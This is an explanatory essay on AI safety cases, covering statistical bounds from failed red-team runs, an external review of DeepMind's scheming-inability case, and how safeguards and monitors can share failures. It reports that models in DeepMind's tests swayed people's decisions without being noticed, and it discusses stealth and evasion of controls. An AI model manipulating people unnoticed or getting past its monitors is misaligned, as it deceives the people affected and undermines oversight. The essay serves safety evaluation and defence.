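Forecasts of model performance are particularly weak on tasks with many steps. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) examined forecasts of benchmark scores made from written descriptions of the tasks. Of the 100 largest errors, 27 involved tasks with several dependent steps. In 32 of the 100, the forecaster underestimated how mistakes compound, which makes a forecast too high and is fairly harmless in a safety case. In another 34, the forecast stayed too close to the score expected from guessing, a mistake that could lead a developer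 to declare a system incapable of something it does well.

For a fair test of the theory, outsiders would need to write new tasks after the system's training has ended. Before anyone runs them, the developer would deposit a list of the tasks it predicts the system will fail, including some short enough that the system should solve them according to a rival theory. If the system solves a few tasks on the list, the developer can narrow its definition of the barrier task, but it has to repeat the test with new tasks because the new definition is untested.

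### What a row of failures can establish

Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent. It fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before such a record would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Success rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
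|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger n, a useful approximation is 3/n, which doctors know as the rule of three. They face the same problem when a treatment has caused no complications yet. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 warning to doctors against reading "none so far" as "no risk".

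*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand. Testing it with a widely used set of 313 prompts would produce no harmful answers 73 percent of the time. The largest of the eight sets in that review, with 2,100 prompts, would still miss the problem about 12 percent of the time.

An attacker gets many attempts too. If evaluators have seen n failures and an attacker can make m attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success could still be as high as

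1 − 0.05^(m/n)

At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, $10,000 buys about 60 attempts. After 300 failures by the evaluators, an attacker with that budget could still have a 45 percent chance of success. To rule out a chance above 5 percent, the evaluators need about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker can afford, or some 3,500 runs, which would cost nearly $600,000. Showing that each attempt has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of success would take 30 million failed runs and about $5 billion.

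These figures assume that the runs are independent, which published counts often don't show. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted challenges, with up to 30 attempts at each. Google, in its Gemini report, counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded, depending on the challenge's complexity. Suppose an evaluator reports 300 failed runs, consisting of 30 attempts on each of ten networks. If the outcome depends entirely on the network, the evaluator has effectively run ten independent trials, and the system might be able to break into a quarter of all such networks.

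The bound also covers only the kinds of task that evaluators sampled. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, states that the trials must come from the situations the system will meet in operation. Statisticians can also estimate the chance of meeting a kind of failure they have never seen. If testers examine 3,000 sessions with a model, and 30 kinds of failure each turn up exactly once, the next session has roughly a 1 percent chance of revealing another new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) checks more cautious bounds of this sort by drawing samples from 4,961 recorded sessions whose failures are already known. Such methods suit ordinary use, where future sessions resemble past ones, but not attacks, because an attacker looks for whatever the testers left out.

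With a good theory, evaluators could widen their coverage by drawing tasks at random from the whole class it describes. The system's failure on 300 different barrier tasks would be much better evidence than 300 failures on one. But the theory could still be wrong about one barrier task in a hundred, and an attacker needs only one such task that leads to the harm.

### Effort, margin and expiry

A clean record also means little if the evaluators didn't try hard to elicit dangerous capabilities. Fine-tuning a model on demonstrations is the best check, but Barnett and Thiergart note that it requires people who can demonstrate the task, which rules out attacks that are still unknown. Evaluators could instead use reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognize success. But Clymer and colleagues consider failure after such training weaker evidence of inability, because the method doesn't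 directly teach a model to explore intelligently. Evaluators' tools are therefore weakest for new plans, which are the subject of an argument from limited generalization.

To show a margin, developers usually look for precursors, weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that these give reliable warning. The dangerous ability may follow a precursor so closely that it arrives before the next scheduled test, or a single improvement, such as a better scaffold, may produce both at once. A developer could respond by testing more often, and at every change to the model or its scaffold.

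How long a safety case should last depends on what the developer is doing while it is in force. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was meant to cover immediate successors for four months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that the case relied on the model lacking planning and other useful abilities, which the company would spend those months improving. The reviewers want measurable conditions that end a case early, such as an update to the model, a jump in test scores, a new use or new information about threats.

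An argument from limited generalization needs a few more conditions that void it. Any one of these events should be enough: a verified success at a barrier task, a new search tool, the release of the weights, or the publication of a technique that makes the harm possible without the barrier task. The last should void the argument even if the system hasn't changed. Someone has to watch for these events and have the authority to withdraw the system. Otherwise the safety case becomes what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a formality used to approve a decision already made.

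### How outsiders examined a real inability argument

The review of DeepMind's case, published in April 2026, is a good model of the scrutiny such an argument should receive. Six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months. DeepMind had argued that Gemini would need both stealth and a basic awareness of its situation to cause severe harm, and that it lacked at least one of them. DeepMind's argument has the same structure as the argument from limited generalization, with those two abilities in place of the barrier task.

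The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, which aims for a conclusion that no credible remaining doubt could change. They first read the case separately, so that they wouldn't all adopt the same view of it. Then they drew their own picture of the system, worked out for themselves how it could lead to harm, and checked each step of the argument for defeaters. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to believe it.

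Assurance 2.0 treats the general idea behind a step in an argument as a theory that needs its own support. DeepMind had not cited any such theory, so the reviewers looked for unstated ones. They wrote down the assumption that severe harm requires both abilities, named it Theory 1, and searched for counterexamples. The clearest were the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents. They also found that DeepMind's cited sources supported the view that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that a "basic" level is the minimum for severe harm. DeepMind had promised threat modelling and examples to support the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, but the reviewers found one short paragraph with a comparison to human employees.

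The tests provided weaker evidence than you would expect from their number. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted these nine as one test, which left about three distinct ones. A model could also fail the awareness tests by giving up early or using its tools badly. Of the five stealth tests, only two gave DeepMind's claim meaningful support. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini doesn't reliably show the tested behaviours, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the underlying abilities in real use.

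DeepMind had also mainly tested the model on its own. The reviewers described the deployed system as having eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve its work. Some of these could supply what the model lacks. A prompt full of internal documents gives a model a lot of information about its situation, and a scaffold can combine steps that look harmless individually. An interpolation argument has the same weakness, because it covers only the model and not the rest of the system.

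The reviewers add that industries where failure can kill many people often require a probability of failure around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this by testing a system only from the outside. By the rule of three, showing it that way would take about three billion runs without a failure.

They may have judged DeepMind too harshly. They had little contact with the company and couldn't tell whether it had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, but they held it to the standards for a deployment decision. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and said that its gaps are typical of the field. Two of them weighed the evidence with formal measures of support, which made them think carefully but produced results that were not directly useful.

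Researchers disagree about how to organize opposition to a safety case. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that people originally proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, and that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. The DeepMind reviewers instead wrote "counter-cases", arguing only that the safety case doesn't prove its claim. A counter-case seems to suit an argument from limited generalization better, because the developer has the burden of proof. A critic needs to find one plausible route to the harm that avoids the barrier task, but doesn't have to show that anyone will take it.

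### What the person who decides has to understand

A safety case can satisfy its reviewers and still mislead the executive who acts on it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that decision-makers be required to show that they understand the case. They argue that this danger is growing because companies are in a hurry and AI can now write coherent documents without anyone understanding them.

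The philosopher Catherine Elgin uses the term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that people know is inaccurate but that helps them see how something works. It is acceptable if it is true enough for the decision at hand. "Models only interpolate" could be a falsehood of this kind. It is probably true enough for an office deciding which of a model's answers to double-check, because an exception would do little harm. It isn't true enough for a company deciding whether to leave an agent unmonitored, since one exception could be a disaster.

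Barrett and colleagues list five things a decision-maker should be able to do: reason from the evidence to the conclusion, explain the case in their own words, predict how a change would affect it, challenge it, and say how to revise it. Prediction seems the most revealing test here. An executive who relies on a model lacking information about some subject should be able to say what happens to the case when the model gains access to a search engine.

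Nobody can understand everything in a long safety case, so decision-makers also list what they don't understand and note whether their decision depends on it. They may trust an expert on a point if they can say why. An executive can probably approve a case without knowing how training adjusts a model's weights. But if the case depends on the model being unable to produce a "new" plan, the executive shouldn't approve it without being able to say what counts as new.

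Four people tried the method for twelve weeks on an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work next to people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The team hoped to reuse DeepMind's safety case but couldn't, because that case assumed the oversight inside Google and dealt only with severe harm, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. In the end, the team changed the decision so that RobotCorp would first pay for more controls and evidence, and decide about deployment later. The exercise suggests that the method raises useful questions. It is unknown whether the method leads to better decisions, because the team designed tests of understanding but did not try them on anyone.

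### Two imaginary systems

An invented example shows how much the argument depends on the system. The harm is an untrained person using an AI system to carry out a dangerous technical process. Specialists agree that the process requires certain measured values, which took years of experiments to find and appear in about 400 documents. The barrier task is to supply those values.

The first system is a small model that answers questions about household appliances. Its developer filtered out 400 documents on the dangerous subject, then trained the model from scratch on 60 million documents, without synthetic text or reinforcement learning. The model has no tools and no memory between conversations, and the developer keeps its weights private. The second system is a frontier agent that can search the web, run code and keep notes. Its developer filtered out the same 400 documents, but also trained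 it on synthetic text and on millions of its own successful attempts at other tasks.

The small model's developer first has to show that the filter worked. Reading a random sample of the filtered data is nearly useless for this. If reviewers read 3,000 documents and find nothing on the subject, then by the same formula used for failed attempts, up to 0.1 percent of the documents could still be about it, which is 60,000 out of 60 million. A better check is to hide 3,000 marked documents on the subject in the raw data and count how many get past the filter. If none do, the filter misses at most 0.1 percent of such documents, and the developer can expect fewer than one of the 400 to remain. This works only if the hidden documents resemble the real ones, including translations and informal summaries.

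The developer also needs evidence that the model can't guess the values. Outsiders choose 300 harmless values from a neighbouring subject that the filter also removed, and the developer predicts that the model will get none of them right. The model fails on all 300, even after the evaluators fine-tune it on general textbooks. It can therefore supply at most about 1 percent of such values, and an untrained user couldn't tell which of its answers were right.

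The argument leaves one gap, because a user who has found some of the documents could paste them into the prompt and ask for an explanation. The developer can exclude this use from the claim, but must then explain in the safety case who would stop such a user.

For the agent, the argument fails at the first step, because the agent can search the web for the values. If the developer blocks the search, the safety case then depends on that block. Even without the web, the model that wrote the synthetic text may have read the 400 documents and repeated their contents. The agent might also calculate some of the values with a simulation, or suggest simple experiments the user could run to measure them. The test with 300 harmless values showed that a weak model can't guess them, but it provides little evidence about a system that can work them out.

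| What the argument needs | Small filtered model | Frontier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition of the barrier task | Holds: reviewers can check answers against a list | Breaks: the definition leaves open whether helping a user measure a value counts |
| Complete record of the data | Holds, if the hidden documents were realistic | Breaks: synthetic text and the web |
| Harm requires the barrier task | Holds, if the specialists are right | Doubtful: the agent might help to find another process |
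| Tested theory of failure | Holds for values that nobody can guess | Breaks for values it could calculate |
| Thorough elicitation | Holds: fine-tuning a small model is cheap | Doubtful: results depend on scaffold and budget |
| Margin for improvement | Holds while the model has no tools | Breaks: the next version may be much stronger |
| Expiry and voiding events | A year, or until it gets tools or the weights leak | Any change of tools, scaffold or model |

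The small model's developer hardly uses the idea of interpolation. It argues that particular facts are missing and that the model is too weak to replace them, and it can test both claims directly. This is also the kind of argument Feakins and colleagues ask for, because it rests on a decision the developer made before training.

### What the agent's developer could argue instead

The agent's developer could test directly whether untrained people succeed at a harmless stand-in for the process with the agent's help. This test would need no theory of generalization and would also reveal routes that bypass the barrier task. If the people fail, the result has the statistical limits described above. If they succeed, the developer can no longer use its inability argument but knows what its safeguards have to prevent.

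Safeguards such as refusals and filters on the agent's answers have an advantage in testing because evaluators can switch them off. *R-BED* recommends running the same attacks with the safeguard on and off, then comparing the highest plausible success rate when it is on to the lowest plausible rate when it is off. Suppose a red team succeeds in 60 of 200 attempts with the safeguard off and in none of 200 with it on. The true success rate is probably at least 25 percent with the safeguard off and at most 1.5 percent with it on, so the safeguard probably stops about 94 percent or more of the attacks that would otherwise work. The 200 failures are much stronger evidence than they would be in an inability test, because the 60 successes show that the red team was competent.

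But this result covers only the attacks that the red team tried. Someone who steals the weights could also run the model without the safeguard, so Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a condition of any such argument, which a true inability argument doesn't need.

The developer could add monitoring, so that an attack has to get past both the safeguard and the monitor. If each misses 1 percent of attacks and they fail independently, both miss only one attack in 10,000. But the same trick might defeat both, perhaps because both use similar language models. *R-BED* gives the general rule for two controls that fail with probabilities a and b:

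max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

Without evidence that the failures are independent, the developer can claim only the upper end of this range, so the monitor may not reduce the 1 percent. The DeepMind reviewers also point out that AI systems can produce more work than human monitors can check, and that people get used to trusting the systems. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without being noticed.

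A safety case that relies on monitoring still needs a claim about what the system can't do. Clymer and colleagues build these cases the same way as inability arguments. A red team lists ways to get past the controls and tries to show that the system can't carry them out. But the claim is much narrower, since it covers only the system's inability to get past these particular controls. The red team knows how the controls work and can practise against them before any attacker does. If a control fails, the developer can repair it and test it again.
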